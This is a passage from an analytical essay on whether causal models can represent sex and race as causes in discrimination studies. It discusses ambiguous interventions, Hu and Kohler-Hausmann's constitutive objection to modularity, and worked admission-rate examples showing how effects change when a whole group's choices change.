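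So there are many possible interventions on sex or race. Weinberger thinks that when people call a variable non-manipulable, the problem is often that it has too many possible interventions, with different effects.

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed this problem in 2004 under the name "ambiguous manipulations". Their example is total cholesterol, which for simplicity we can treat as the sum of LDL and HDL. High LDL and low HDL are both associated with heart disease. Suppose that every 10 extra units of LDL raise a patient's risk by 1 percentage point and every 10 extra units of HDL lower it by 2. A doctor who raises the total from 200 to 230 could produce any of these results:

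| Extra LDL | Extra HDL | Change in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | +3 points |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | −6 points |

The effect of raising total cholesterol by 30 has no single value, just as the effect of scoring 100 more points on a two-part test had no single value.

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman similarly argued that studies of obesity and mortality need to specify the intervention, because diet and exercise may have different effects on mortality even if they give a person the same body mass index. Pearl replied that do(obesity = x) refers to a minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves diet and exercise alone, as if nature could add 1% to the fat content of a muscle. He compared it to the air pressure in a tyre. Pressure can't change unless the volume, temperature or amount of gas does, but we can still talk about its effect on how bumpy the ride is.

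This is a good reply if the outcome depends only on the value reached, not on how someone reached it. Diet and exercise are two ways of reaching a state, and a model can represent the state separately from both. But LDL and HDL make up total cholesterol. Two patients with a total of 230 can be in different states, and specifying a minimal change to the total doesn't settle which state we mean. Pearl accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy and that obesity should ideally be described by many factors. He also says that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" gives a range of results unless the modeller adds assumptions. "Raise the total to 230" also gives a range of results, which in the example runs from −6 to +3 points if neither part falls.

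"Change this applicant's sex to male" seems to be another. The table shows what several versions of this change could do in the Berkeley example if the committee sees only a paper application.

| What changes | When | Effect on choice of department | Effect on the committee's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromosomes | At conception | Possible, through the whole life that follows | Possible, through the whole life that follows |
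| Hormones | From puberty or in adulthood | Possible if the change comes before the choice | None directly, unless the file reveals it |
| Appearance | In adulthood | Possible if others treat her differently before she chooses | None directly, unless there is a photograph |
| Legal status | When the register changes | Possible if the law or university rules restrict her choice | Possible if the form shows her legal sex |
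| Upbringing | In childhood | Possible, through interests and schooling | Only through her record and choice of department, if the form still says "female" |

In the Berkeley diagram, the arrow from S to Department makes most sense if S is upbringing, while the arrow from S to Admission makes most sense if S is the entry on the application form. A change of chromosomes could affect both upbringing and the entry, but it might also change the applicant's grades and whether she applies to Berkeley at all. Weinberger recommends specifying the intervention, but adds that the researcher must also show that it is a suitable test for discrimination. One could go further and replace S with separate variables for upbringing and the entry on the form, each of which would have an intervention that we can describe.

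### Splitting a category into separable components

Robins and Richardson proposed this kind of split in 2010 for treatments such as smoking. Smokers take in both nicotine and the other substances in cigarettes, and non-smokers take in neither, but we can imagine a cigarette without nicotine. The separable direct effect is the change in the outcome when one component changes and the other stays fixed. Defining it does not require a term like Y(s′, D(s)), because a single experiment could set the two components to different values.

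Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, apply the idea to gender, race and whether a student is still learning English. They want to explain why equally able students from different groups sometimes have different chances of answering a test question correctly. One example is a mathematics question about basketball, which had the largest gap between the sexes on the 1987 SAT, a US college admissions test. About 27% more males than females got it right. Suk and Lyu propose changing exposure to male-dominated sports instead of gender, for instance by giving students a short lesson on the rules of basketball.

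The SAT data contain no such lessons, so the method needs strong assumptions:

- Being a boy always goes with high exposure to these sports, and being a girl always goes with low exposure.
- Among students with the same exposure and ability, gender makes no further difference to the answer.
- Changing exposure does not change ability in algebra.

Suk and Lyu think the first of these "likely held strictly in the 1980s", but that is hard to believe, since some American girls played basketball then and some boys did not. The second rules out every other explanation for the gap, such as a difference in willingness to guess.

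If there is no confounding, the estimated effect of exposure is the difference between the proportions of boys and girls of the same ability who answer correctly. If 70% of the boys and 50% of the girls do, the method attributes all 20 points to exposure. A researcher who treated gender itself as the cause would calculate the same number, so only the assumptions justify interpreting it as the effect of exposure. An experiment could test those assumptions. If the basketball lesson raised the girls' rate only to 60%, either the lesson had not made up the whole difference in exposure or something else accounted for the other 10 points.

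The components must also be separable. A question on a 2019 New York algebra exam required students to know how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. Suk and Lyu split the status of English learner into knowledge of English words and the ability to follow lessons in English. The first is supposed to affect the answer without affecting algebra ability, and the second to affect the answer only through algebra ability. A few minutes of teaching the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-" before the exam would probably affect the answer without affecting algebra ability. A general improvement in vocabulary might affect both, since a student who knows more words can also follow more of the mathematics lessons.

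In their analysis of real data, Suk and Lyu used the answers of 2,200 US adults to a mathematics test. They found evidence that knowledge of English words affected answers to two of the questions, even among people of equal mathematical ability. They measured this knowledge by whether people scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test, and they treated the result as identical to English-language background. This makes the first assumption true by definition, but it also means that the analysis covers only vocabulary and no other part of a person's language background.

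The cigarette example works because we know from chemistry that nicotine can be removed. In the test data, gender and exposure are assumed always to vary together, so evidence that they could be separated has to come from elsewhere. Suk and Lyu defend the assumption by saying that gender consists of roles, expectations and "culturally specific exposures", as well as causing different social experiences. If that is right, a lesson that gives girls the boys' exposure changes part of their gender, and exposure is not a separate effect that an experimenter could change while holding gender fixed.

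## The argument that sex is partly made up of its supposed effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann treat the choice of department much as Suk and Lyu treat exposure to sports, as part of gender. They argue that the tendency of men and women to choose different subjects is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society, so an arrow from Sex to Department misrepresents the relation. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

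1. A causal model with a variable for sex treats sex as separate from its effects, so that each mechanism could change while the others stayed the same.
2. The sex that matters for discrimination is a social status, not merely a bodily trait.
3. Social patterns, such as more men than women applying to study mathematics, are part of what makes this status what it is.
4. If one thing is part of what makes another what it is, the two are not modular with respect to each other.
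5. Therefore, a model that splits the effects of sex into direct and indirect ones misdescribes sex.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of modularity, and the argument requires nothing stronger. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also claim that a modular model treats sex as an inherent trait of the individual, no different in kind from having size 8 feet. They relabel Pearl's variable "Gender" as "Sex" because they think modellers are really referring to things such as chromosomes and hormones. This stronger claim doesn't follow. Citizenship is a purely legal status, but we can still ask how it affects wages, because a government can naturalise someone who stays in the same job.

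### Causes and constituents

On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account, a cause and its effect exist independently, and the cause comes first, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. In a constitutive relation, one thing is part of what makes another the kind of thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule, rather than something that produces one a moment later. Similarly, having students and academic departments is part of what makes an institution a university.

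The two relations are easy to confuse because people can cite either one to answer a "why" question. If someone asks why John is Catholic, one answer is that his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. Another is that he goes to Mass and accepts the Church's teachings, which is what being Catholic consists in.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) had already based an account of discrimination on this distinction. It argues that we can't define racial discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race and nothing else, because race is not a trait that can be changed in isolation. On this account, people who say that something happened "because of race" are giving a constitutive explanation, which refers to the social meanings and relations that make up the category. For example, Kohler-Hausmann takes a white driver who says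 "I didn't get a speeding ticket because I am white" to mean that being white, as a social type, includes a presumption that one is not a criminal and deserves leniency.

Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as cowardice, that both describe and judge an act. An act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires theories of what makes up the category and of what is fair, and Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leaves both for other work.

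Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a wine glass that breaks when a spoon hits it. The glass's molecular structure makes it fragile enough for a blow to break it, which is a constitutive explanation, while the spoon's blow is the causal explanation of why it broke when it did. But the two explanations are compatible. In the same way, the driver's race could have made the difference at this traffic stop, given what race means in the United States. Needing a constitutive explanation therefore doesn't rule out a causal one.

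A second illustration is an island where a privileged class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist wants to know whether stepping aside is a form of debasement. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the anthropologist can't find out by asking what would happen if only someone's cape and stick changed, because without them people would no longer recognize that person as a Royal.

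This is a good objection to using the experiment to find out what rank means on the island, but it doesn't show that the experiment is impossible. The anthropologist could borrow one man's cape and stick and watch whether people still step aside for him, without changing the island's customs. The result would show whether people respond to these signs, but she would need to study the customs to learn why stepping aside is humiliating.

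### Thin and thick constructionism

Premises 2 and 3 depend on the idea that sex is socially constructed, which can mean two things. Mossé and colleagues call a kind causally constructed if its members have their characteristic features and effects because of how people classify them. A kind is constitutively constructed if belonging to it consists largely in social facts, such as a person's social position.

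Premise 3 requires constitutive construction, and even that may not be enough. Citizenship is constitutively constructed, since being a citizen consists of having a certain legal standing. That standing arguably includes the right to live in the country, but it doesn't include higher wages, even if citizens earn more everywhere. So a status can be entirely social and still have effects that are not parts of it. Mossé and colleagues report that Weinberger makes this objection about race, arguing that even if race is socially constructed, it doesn't follow that it is made up of its signals, such as names.

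For gender, Mossé and colleagues quote the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition, on which a person is a woman if and only if she is systematically subordinated in some respect (economic, political, legal, social and so on) and is "marked" for this treatment by real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. On this definition, subordination is part of being a woman and can't simply be an effect of it.

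To see whether this makes the model non-modular, let W be 1 for a woman and M be 1 for someone with the marking features. Suppose for simplicity that people can be subordinated only economically, politically or legally, and let E, P and L, respectively, be 1 for someone subordinated in these ways. Then W = 1 exactly when M = 1 and at least one of E, P and L is 1. This has the form C = g(A, B), like the total score on a test, so some combinations of values are impossible. For example, nobody can be a woman in this sense if E, P and L are all 0.

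However, if a model contains only W and E, all four combinations of their values are possible. A woman who is economically equal still counts as a woman if the law subordinates her, and a man can be subordinated economically for some other reason. So premise 4 is too simple as a claim about settability, because a category can consist partly of disadvantage and still be separable from each particular disadvantage.

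The modeller still faces a difficulty, because W can change from 1 to 0 in two ways while E stays at 0. The person could lose the marking features, or she could keep them and gain political and legal equality. These changes might affect her chances of admission differently, so "the effect of being a woman" would be ambiguous in the same way as the effect of raising total cholesterol.

Views of race differ over how much belongs in its definition. For thin constructionists, membership in a race rests on appearance and ancestry alone, though society gives them importance. Thick constructionists hold that social position and social meanings are also part of what race is. Mossé and colleagues describe two thick views:

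- The philosopher Paul Taylor adds a person's position in the social conditions that go statistically with appearance and ancestry, including employment, insurance and housing.
- The philosopher Charles Mills lists seven criteria for racial identification: bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's own awareness of that ancestry, other people's awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification.

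In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) defends a thick view that gives statistics a more central role. On this view, to be raced is to occupy, on the basis of physical traits, the social position that certain statistical regularities indicate. Hu concludes that someone who acts on the correlations that make up this position is thereby acting on race. For example, if living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of the position, a lender who rejects applicants because of their neighbourhood is rejecting them because of race.

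The main argument for thick views of race is that appearance and ancestry don't always determine how a person is classified. Some people pass as members of another race, and some would be classified differently if they moved to another country. Mossé and colleagues say that constitutive views of gender appeal to people partly because they seem to make sense of transgender and genderqueer identities.

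One objection to thick views is that they would let people change race too easily, for instance by attending a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that race is made up of so many attributes that changing one need not change a person's race. They add that a white student's choice of such a university arguably still belongs to the basis of race, because it has a racial meaning even though the student remains white. This seems a reasonable defence of thick constructionism, but it weakens the case against modularity. If the student can change university and remain white, race and university can be set separately, whether or not one is part of the other.

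Thin constructionists reject premise 3 for race. So do people who think race is biological, such as the philosopher Quayshawn Spencer, who in one paper identifies races with overlapping genetic clusters of people. Someone who thinks sex is only a matter of bodies will reject the premise for sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people who think race is social find it inconceivable without hierarchy, while others think egalitarian race relations are possible. If the second group is right, at least some of today's inequalities are not essential to race.

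Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue for constructionism with three examples rather than a full defence, which they say would need a paper of its own.

### Catholicism and papal infallibility

A researcher who wants to know how being Catholic affects an outcome such as getting a job might draw arrows from "Catholic" to believing in the resurrection of Christ, accepting papal infallibility and going to Sunday Mass, or draw the arrows the other way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both diagrams are wrong, because these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is. If the researcher controls for belief in the resurrection, it is unclear what the remaining effect of being Catholic would be an effect of.

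Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then apply the do-operator to the diagram. Suppose an intervention replaces Sunday Mass with Saturday Shabbat at a temple. Under modularity, everything else stays the same. The category "Catholic" would therefore keep its present meaning and its other effects even if every Catholic made the switch, a conclusion they find absurd.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can vary. Their character Clara is a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. We could easily tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but doesn't believe in papal infallibility, and see how the employer responds, so independent settability holds for individual Catholics. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the problem arises at the level of the religion. However many individuals reject infallibility, the Pope remains, in their phrase, "a Catholic-y thing",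 and an employer's response to Clara will depend on that.

They imagine a change to the religion itself, in which the Pope declares that popes are no longer infallible and abolishes the position of head of the Church. They say this would change both what "Catholic" means and how being Catholic affects outcomes. The second change would violate mechanism invariance, because the equation linking being Catholic to getting a job would change.

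Whether settability would fail too depends on what is essential to the religion. The Church defined papal infallibility as dogma only in 1870, and there were Catholics long before that, so the Catholic Church can clearly exist without the dogma. Belief in the resurrection is more plausibly essential. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge in a footnote that infallibility may not be constitutive of Catholicism. They claim only that if it is constitutive, it is not modular.

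In the same discussion, they answer Pearl's example of catching a falling object. They say that when we try to grab a social object, it turns into a different object with unfamiliar properties. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which we can't assume will behave like water.

This answer works well for the parts a category can't exist without, but it is less convincing for the others. A university that closes its philosophy department is still a university, and most of what we knew about it still applies. A Church without an infallible Pope might be more like that university than like the hydroxide ion. Even if changing one part alters the whole, we have to find out how much the whole's effects change.

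### Mathematics as "a male-y thing"

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to a fuller version of Pearl's Berkeley diagram, in which an applicant's gender also influences her career objectives. According to them, the diagram implies that sex would still mean the same thing if men and women had the same career objectives and applied to the same departments, and that mathematics would still mean the same thing if it did not attract more men than women. They think both implications are false. They call mathematics "a male-y thing", by which they mean that more men apply to study it and that decision-makers associate it with men.

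Independent settability doesn't fail in this example. Any woman can apply to mathematics, and in the worked example 30% of them did.

Mechanism invariance might well fail. Suppose mathematics favours men by 14 points, as in one version of the worked example, because the committee imagines mathematicians as men. If women had made up half of its applicants for the past twenty years, the committee might have lost this habit, and the gap might have shrunk. The admission equation would then have changed along with the pattern of applications.

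But this could happen whether or not the pattern is part of what sex is. A thin constructionist can explain it entirely in terms of causes, since past applications shape the committee's expectations, which in turn shape its decisions. The model would then be leaving out a variable, like the one that ignored the limit of 279 places in mathematics. The example gives us a reason to doubt invariance, but it doesn't establish premise 3.

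Timing is another problem for premise 3. People usually class an applicant as female at birth, about two decades before she chooses a department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that constitutive relations hold at a single moment, so it is hard to see how her later choice could be part of what made her female as a child. Mossé and colleagues make a similar point about job applications. An employer's decision can't be part of an applicant's race at the time she applies, because the employer hasn't made it yet. They think a causal relation better represents the power of race to produce later disadvantages.

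The natural reply is that sex is partly made up of the general pattern of choices, which existed before this applicant was born, and not of her own choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do distinguish what makes up a category from what makes someone a member of it. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* illustrates this with a society that believes in witches. People there associate witches with pointed hats and flying on brooms, but officially a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck. An anthropologist could conclude that the category exists because of practices that control and denigrate women who don't conform. Those practices would then explain what sort of category it is, even though weight determines who counts as a witch.

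As with sex, they think social relations make race what it is, though appearance and ancestry may decide who belongs to a race in our society. They set aside the question of membership because researchers can study how people perceive race without answering it.

That is reasonable for a study of perception, but the variables in the Berkeley diagram describe individual people. If sex is partly made up of the general pattern, S and D can still vary separately. Premise 3 then avoids the problem of timing, but it no longer supports the conclusion that this S and this D can't belong in one model.

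Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably answer that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general dependencies. They say that we care about individuals in the data only because what happens to them is evidence about the relations between features and categories. This answer isn't quite enough, because a general claim can still be about individuals. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim about what happens to people who smoke, not about the social category of smokers.

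Hu's thick account of race could better link the category to the individual if extended to sex. A woman would then occupy a position whose members tend to be steered away from mathematics. She would hold that position before choosing a department, which would remove the timing problem. But the tendency would apply to her whichever department she chose, so her choice could still vary while her sex stayed the same. Only the objection's doubt about invariance remains, and its strength depends on how many applicants the intervention covers.

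### Attached earlobes

Premise 2 requires that sex be a social status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue for this by asking what sex must be like for sex discrimination to be a special kind of wrong.

They imagine an admissions officer who turns down applicants with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them. A modeller could draw an arrow from Attached Earlobes to Admission that looks just like the arrow from Sex to Admission. The officer's decision may be irrational and unkind, and it may violate her duty to judge applicants by their academic promise. But it is not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no meaning in our society beyond the shape of the ear.

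Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then imagine that earlobes do come to matter. Society encourages people with attached earlobes to study the humanities and discourages them from studying mathematics, and these people do worse than others in many areas of life. We would then want a law against earlobe discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say this is because being in the earlobe category would now mean both having a certain kind of ear and being treated as a type of person suited to the humanities. They conclude that the categories we protect from discrimination must consist of more than a shared trait.

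Hu gives a real-life parallel in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020). If employers called back more applicants named Katie than applicants named Claire, we wouldn't conclude that they were prejudiced against Claires, because Claires aren't a social group. When employers favour Greg over Jamal, we rely on what we already know about race to conclude that race is involved.

The earlobe example is convincing as a moral claim. The two admissions officers do the same thing to their applicants, but only one decision is part of a much larger pattern of disadvantage. Kohler-Hausmann goes further and sees no way for a non-constructionist to distinguish discrimination from general unfairness or inefficiency.

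But it doesn't follow that the larger pattern is part of the trait. A crowd can make shouting "fire" dangerous, but the crowd is not part of the shout. A thin constructionist can accept everything in the earlobe story and still say that the trait is just an ear shape that society has made important. On that view, earlobe discrimination would be a special wrong because of how society treats people with that trait. Someone who thinks sex is purely bodily can say the same about sex.

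The example as originally told gives no reason to think that settability or invariance fails. Earlobes and department choice can vary separately, and nothing suggests that changing either would change the admission equation. In the imagined society, attached earlobes have different effects once people start caring about earlobes. The equation therefore depends on social conditions, and invariance could fail if those conditions changed. But earlobes and department choice would still vary separately, because someone with attached earlobes could defy expectations and study mathematics.

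Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, raise a related problem for arguments that start from discrimination. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that she is Black. Singh and Wodak argue that we must explain her rejection in the same way as the rejection of an applicant who is Black. Since the first applicant's actual race can't explain her rejection, the second applicant's race can't be the best explanation either. They conclude that we can't infer that race is real from the existence of racial discrimination.

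Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept much of this, since their anthropologist can study the treatment of witches without believing that anyone is a witch. But it limits what the earlobe argument can establish. Several theories about the nature of sex are compatible with the claims that people attach meanings to sex and that these meanings make discrimination worse.

### What happens to the direct effect

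Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw a conclusion about the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Suppose someone set every indirect effect of being female to the value it would have for a man, so that women had the same career objectives as men and applied to the same departments. Under modularity, the direct effect of sex on admission would be unchanged and would still count as discrimination. But if the earlobe argument is right, sex discrimination is distinctively wrong because of patterns like these differences between women and men. If enough of them disappeared, turning down a woman for her sex would become more like turning down someone for having attached earlobes.

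They conclude that the direct effect can't be what makes an act discriminatory. For the same reason, they reject the usual grounds for separating intentional discrimination from practices that merely have unequal results. They don't think every decision that takes sex into account is wrong, since whether it is wrong depends on a further theory of what is fair.

In *Direct Effects*, Hu argues that the size of a direct effect also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose one diagram has a single arrow from race to wages, and another adds a variable for a worker's position in a segmented labour market, where Black and white workers tend to hold different kinds of jobs. If white workers earn $5 an hour more than Black workers on average, and $3 of this comes from the difference in jobs, the direct effect of race is $5 in the first diagram and $2 in the second. If discrimination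 is the direct effect, the two modellers disagree about how much discrimination there is, even though they may agree on all the facts.

As Hu acknowledges, statisticians find it unremarkable that adding variables to a diagram changes a direct effect. For example, the direct effect of smoking on death is smaller in a diagram that includes lung cancer, but nobody infers that lung cancer is part of smoking. So the fact that a direct effect depends on which variables are included is not evidence for premise 3.

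Hu also argues that, with race, the choice of variables expresses a view about what race is. Drawing the labour market as a separate variable treats a worker's position in it as something other than race, and a thick constructionist such as Taylor would disagree. If a modeller keeps adding variables for neighbourhood, schooling and family history, the direct effect may shrink to nothing, and the charge of discrimination would disappear with it. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who defines discrimination as the effect that remains after these variables are added. A thin constructionist could make the same criticism, because an employer can wrong a worker by holding her neighbourhood against her even if it is not part of her race.

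The three examples are therefore not enough to establish the full conclusion, that splitting the effects of sex misdescribes it. If S stands for a bodily trait or an entry on a form, it can vary separately from department, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann will object that such a variable leaves out what makes discrimination wrong. If S stands for the whole social status, including the patterns that give it meaning, it overlaps with some of its supposed effects, and a modeller can't treat those patterns as separate from it. A modeller who says that S stands for the trait or the entry can still calculate its direct effect and leave its moral importance to a separate argument.

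### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to keep using diagrams. They praise Pearl for making researchers state their assumptions about how the world works, and they propose adding a second kind of diagram, which they call a constitutive diagram. It would show how social practices, beliefs and regularities combine to make up a category such as sex. Researchers could use it to ask how the category's meaning would change if some of those elements were altered.

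For sex, such a diagram might link the category to the association of mathematics with men, the different career advice girls and boys receive, and the division of work at home. A court or university could then debate which of these it is wrong to act on.

The proposal is still a sketch. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare two ways of drawing arrows between "Catholic" and its beliefs and practices, but they don't give rules for drawing a constitutive diagram or for drawing conclusions from one. They say they do not explore the different philosophical approaches to deciding what is constitutive. Data can sometimes show that a causal diagram is missing an arrow, and a constitutive diagram would need a similar check, such as a test for whether career advice is part of sex or an effect of it. Without such a test, two researchers who disagree about premise 3 would simply draw different diagrams.

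Their 2024 article on perceived race instead changes the notation for causal effects so that every person's record describes someone whom others see as belonging to a particular race. Mossé and colleagues represent constitutive relations as links between two causal models, one less detailed than the other.

Hu's more recent work focuses on how moral judgements enter into causal claims. According to the abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused an outcome beg the question. A forthcoming paper, *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, argues that for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts.

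In *Racial difference and difference-making*, a talk at the University of Massachusetts, Hu (2026) returned to the problem behind premise 3. Most scholars now think that social inequalities define race, but to find out what race causes, a researcher has to compare people who are otherwise equal. Making them equal removes the differences that are supposed to define their races. Hu's stated aim was to resolve this tension "without giving up on the scientific project of causal inquiry about race".

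## Changing one person and changing a whole society

An equation can still hold when one applicant changes but fail when everyone does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic, or even a group of Catholics, can skip Mass without changing Catholicism. Their claim is about the religion as a whole. For Berkeley, the corresponding question is what would happen if women in general applied to mathematics as often as men do, not whether one woman could apply.

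### A rule that depends on who applies

Take the university with two departments again, and suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. As before, 70% of the men and 30% of the women choose mathematics, and the rest choose history, which admits 20% of applicants of either sex. Mathematics admits 60% of men. But its admission rate for women now depends on q, the share of women among its applicants:

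admission rate for women in mathematics = 0.4 + 0.4q.

Perhaps the committee finds it easier to imagine a woman as a mathematician when it reads more applications from women. At present q is 0.3, so mathematics admits 52% of its female applicants, and the university admits 0.3 × 52% + 0.7 × 20% = 29.6% of women overall.

Now suppose that women start choosing departments in the same proportions as men. A model that keeps the mathematics admission rate for women fixed at 52% predicts an overall rate for women of 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 20% = 42.4%. But q has risen to 0.5, so mathematics now admits 60% of women, and the true overall rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%, the same as for men.

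The size of the error depends on how many women move from history to mathematics:

| Women who move | q | True rate for women in mathematics | Overall rate for women if 52% is fixed | True overall rate for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 52.0% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 52.0% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 54.5% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| 200 | 0.42 | 56.7% | 36.0% | 38.3% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 60.0% | 42.4% | 48.0% |

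The fixed rate is very accurate for the first woman who moves. Her chance of admission rises from 20% to 52%, and her application raises the rate for women in mathematics by less than 0.03 of a percentage point, which is too small to detect. But 300 other women benefit from that increase, so her move produces about 0.32 extra admissions through her own chances and about 0.08 through theirs. After 400 such moves, a calculation using the fixed rate includes 128 extra admissions but leaves out another 56.

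This is easy to miss in the notation for potential outcomes, because Y(s, d) includes only an applicant's own sex and department. Writing the outcome this way assumes that other people's choices don't affect it, which statisticians call "no interference". Kohler-Hausmann lists a version of this assumption among the conditions for estimating the effect of perceived race, namely that one decision-maker's response must not depend on which candidates other decision-makers see. In the mathematics department, the assumption is almost exactly true when we change one applicant but badly wrong when we change 400.

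The direct effect changes too. Being a man rather than a woman currently raises an applicant's chance of admission in mathematics by 8 percentage points, but the difference falls to zero once women choose departments as men do. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that a modular model keeps the direct effect constant therefore applies to the model with a fixed 52%.

Which intervention matters depends on the question. A woman whom the mathematics department rejected last year wants to know how the committee would have treated her application if it had come from a man, given the applicants it actually had. To answer her question, q should stay at 0.3. A dean planning to encourage more women to apply needs to know what happens as q rises, and would underestimate the benefit by keeping q at 0.3. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that knowing how women would fare if men and women applied at equal rates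 helps anyone decide whether the present committee discriminates. Their doubt seems justified for the rejected woman's question. In the example, a court that considered only equal application rates would find no difference between the sexes in mathematics and overlook the actual 8-point difference.

### Adding the share of women to the model

The modeller can fix the equation by including q as a variable. When women change their choices, q changes but the rule 0.4 + 0.4q stays the same. Mechanism invariance then holds for the new equation, much as it would in the example of the 279 places if the model included the number of applicants.

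However, q describes the whole group of applicants, which is unusual for a variable in a diagram about individuals. Each applicant's choice of department is also a tiny part of q. Kohler-Hausmann notes that the "treatment" for a neighbourhood or a school might be a measure of its population's composition, while for a person it would be a racial status. The two kinds of treatment need separate variables. Setting one woman's department to mathematics barely changes q, whereas setting q to 0.5 means changing the choices of hundreds of people.

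The repaired model may also need a loop. If women hear that mathematics has started admitting more of them, more may apply, which raises q and therefore the admission rate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann warn that if an intervention can change what a category means, the diagram may no longer be acyclic (free of loops). Giving each year its own variables removes this particular loop, because this year's admissions then affect next year's applications.

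Finding the formula is harder, because last year's records contain only one value of q and so fit several formulas equally well. A constant rate of 52%, a rate of 0.46 + 0.2q and a rate of 0.4 + 0.4q all give 52% when q is 0.3, but they give 52%, 56% and 60% when q is 0.5. To choose between them, a researcher needs departments or years with different shares of women, and these will usually differ in other ways.

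Kohler-Hausmann describes an extreme version of this difficulty. Suppose someone wants to know the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay on some national outcome. It is unclear what would be left to compare after removing each country's history, institutions, culture and language. She accepts that researchers could group countries by features such as resources or political history and compare outcomes between the groups. Comparing departments with different values of q does the same on a smaller scale, and it is easier because mathematics departments have more in common than countries do.

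### Has the category changed as well as the number?

A constructivist can accept the formula and still think it leaves something out. When women make up half of the applicants, mathematics is no longer "a male-y thing", and being a woman no longer includes belonging to a group that people steer away from mathematics. On this view, the rise in q is a sign that the category itself has changed, so being a woman is no longer quite the same cause. The modeller says instead that the same cause now operates in different circumstances.

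Both descriptions fit an admission rate of 48%, so that rate doesn't show which is correct. Comparing two ways of reaching the same q would be more informative. In one case, girls grow up with the same encouragement as boys, and women come to make up half of the mathematics applicants. In the other, women choose as before, but the university allows only 300 men to apply to mathematics, which also makes q equal to 0.5. The formula predicts that the mathematics department will admit 60% of women in both cases. If it still admits only 52% in the second case, the committee was responding to something that usually accompanies q, such as a belief about whether women are suited to mathematics, rather than to q itself.

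That result would show that social meanings matter. But it wouldn't show that they are part of what sex is, because the modeller could replace q with a variable for the committee's beliefs and look for a stable rule again.

One could also check whether other mechanisms change at the same time. The formula doesn't describe how physics departments, schools or employers treat women. If all of them began to treat women differently, even in places where the share of women had stayed the same, a change in the meaning of the category would be a natural explanation. A change in public attitudes that influenced each of them separately could also explain it, and a thin constructionist would prefer that explanation.

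So probably no single result would force anyone to accept the constructivist description. A long record of failures would be stronger evidence. If every new variable gave a rule that broke down at the next social change, researchers would have little reason to keep believing that a stable set of mechanisms existed. But if 0.4 + 0.4q correctly predicted the rates in twenty departments with very different shares of women, the idea that the category had changed would add nothing to the prediction, though it might still matter morally. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the reason to care about how committees use sex is that we want to change these patterns, "so that math no longer is a male-y thing", and we can't judge whether that is a good reason from a formula for admission rates.

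### Poverty and names

Kohler-Hausmann raises the same worry about race. She takes the metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks to suggest that the category's causal properties would stay the same if someone changed its elements one at a time. She thinks this would be false if those elements and the way they fit together give the category its meaning and effects.

She similarly asks why VanderWeele and Robinson, who imagine equalising socioeconomic status, assume that race would be related to health in the same way in such a different world. The earlier calculation cut the poverty rate among Black adults to 20% but kept their disease rates at 30% for the poor and 15% for everyone else, which left a gap of 5 points. Suppose that some doctors now offer Black patients less treatment because they assume that these patients can't pay. If that assumption faded as poverty fell, the two disease rates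 might drop to 27% and 12%. The overall rate would then be 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 12% = 15%, against 13% for white adults, leaving a gap of 2 points instead of 5.

One Black family that escaped poverty last year would still meet doctors who assumed it was poor, so the old rates may be right for that family. They may be too high or too low for the policy. For example, white resentment of the policy might make some doctors treat Black patients worse.

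Names could lose their meaning in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people called Jamal apply for jobs in a city each year, and 950 of them are Black. If 20 white applicants borrow the name, 93% of the Jamals are still Black, and an employer has no reason to read the name differently. But if 4,000 white applicants borrow it, only 19% are Black, and the name becomes evidence that an applicant is white.

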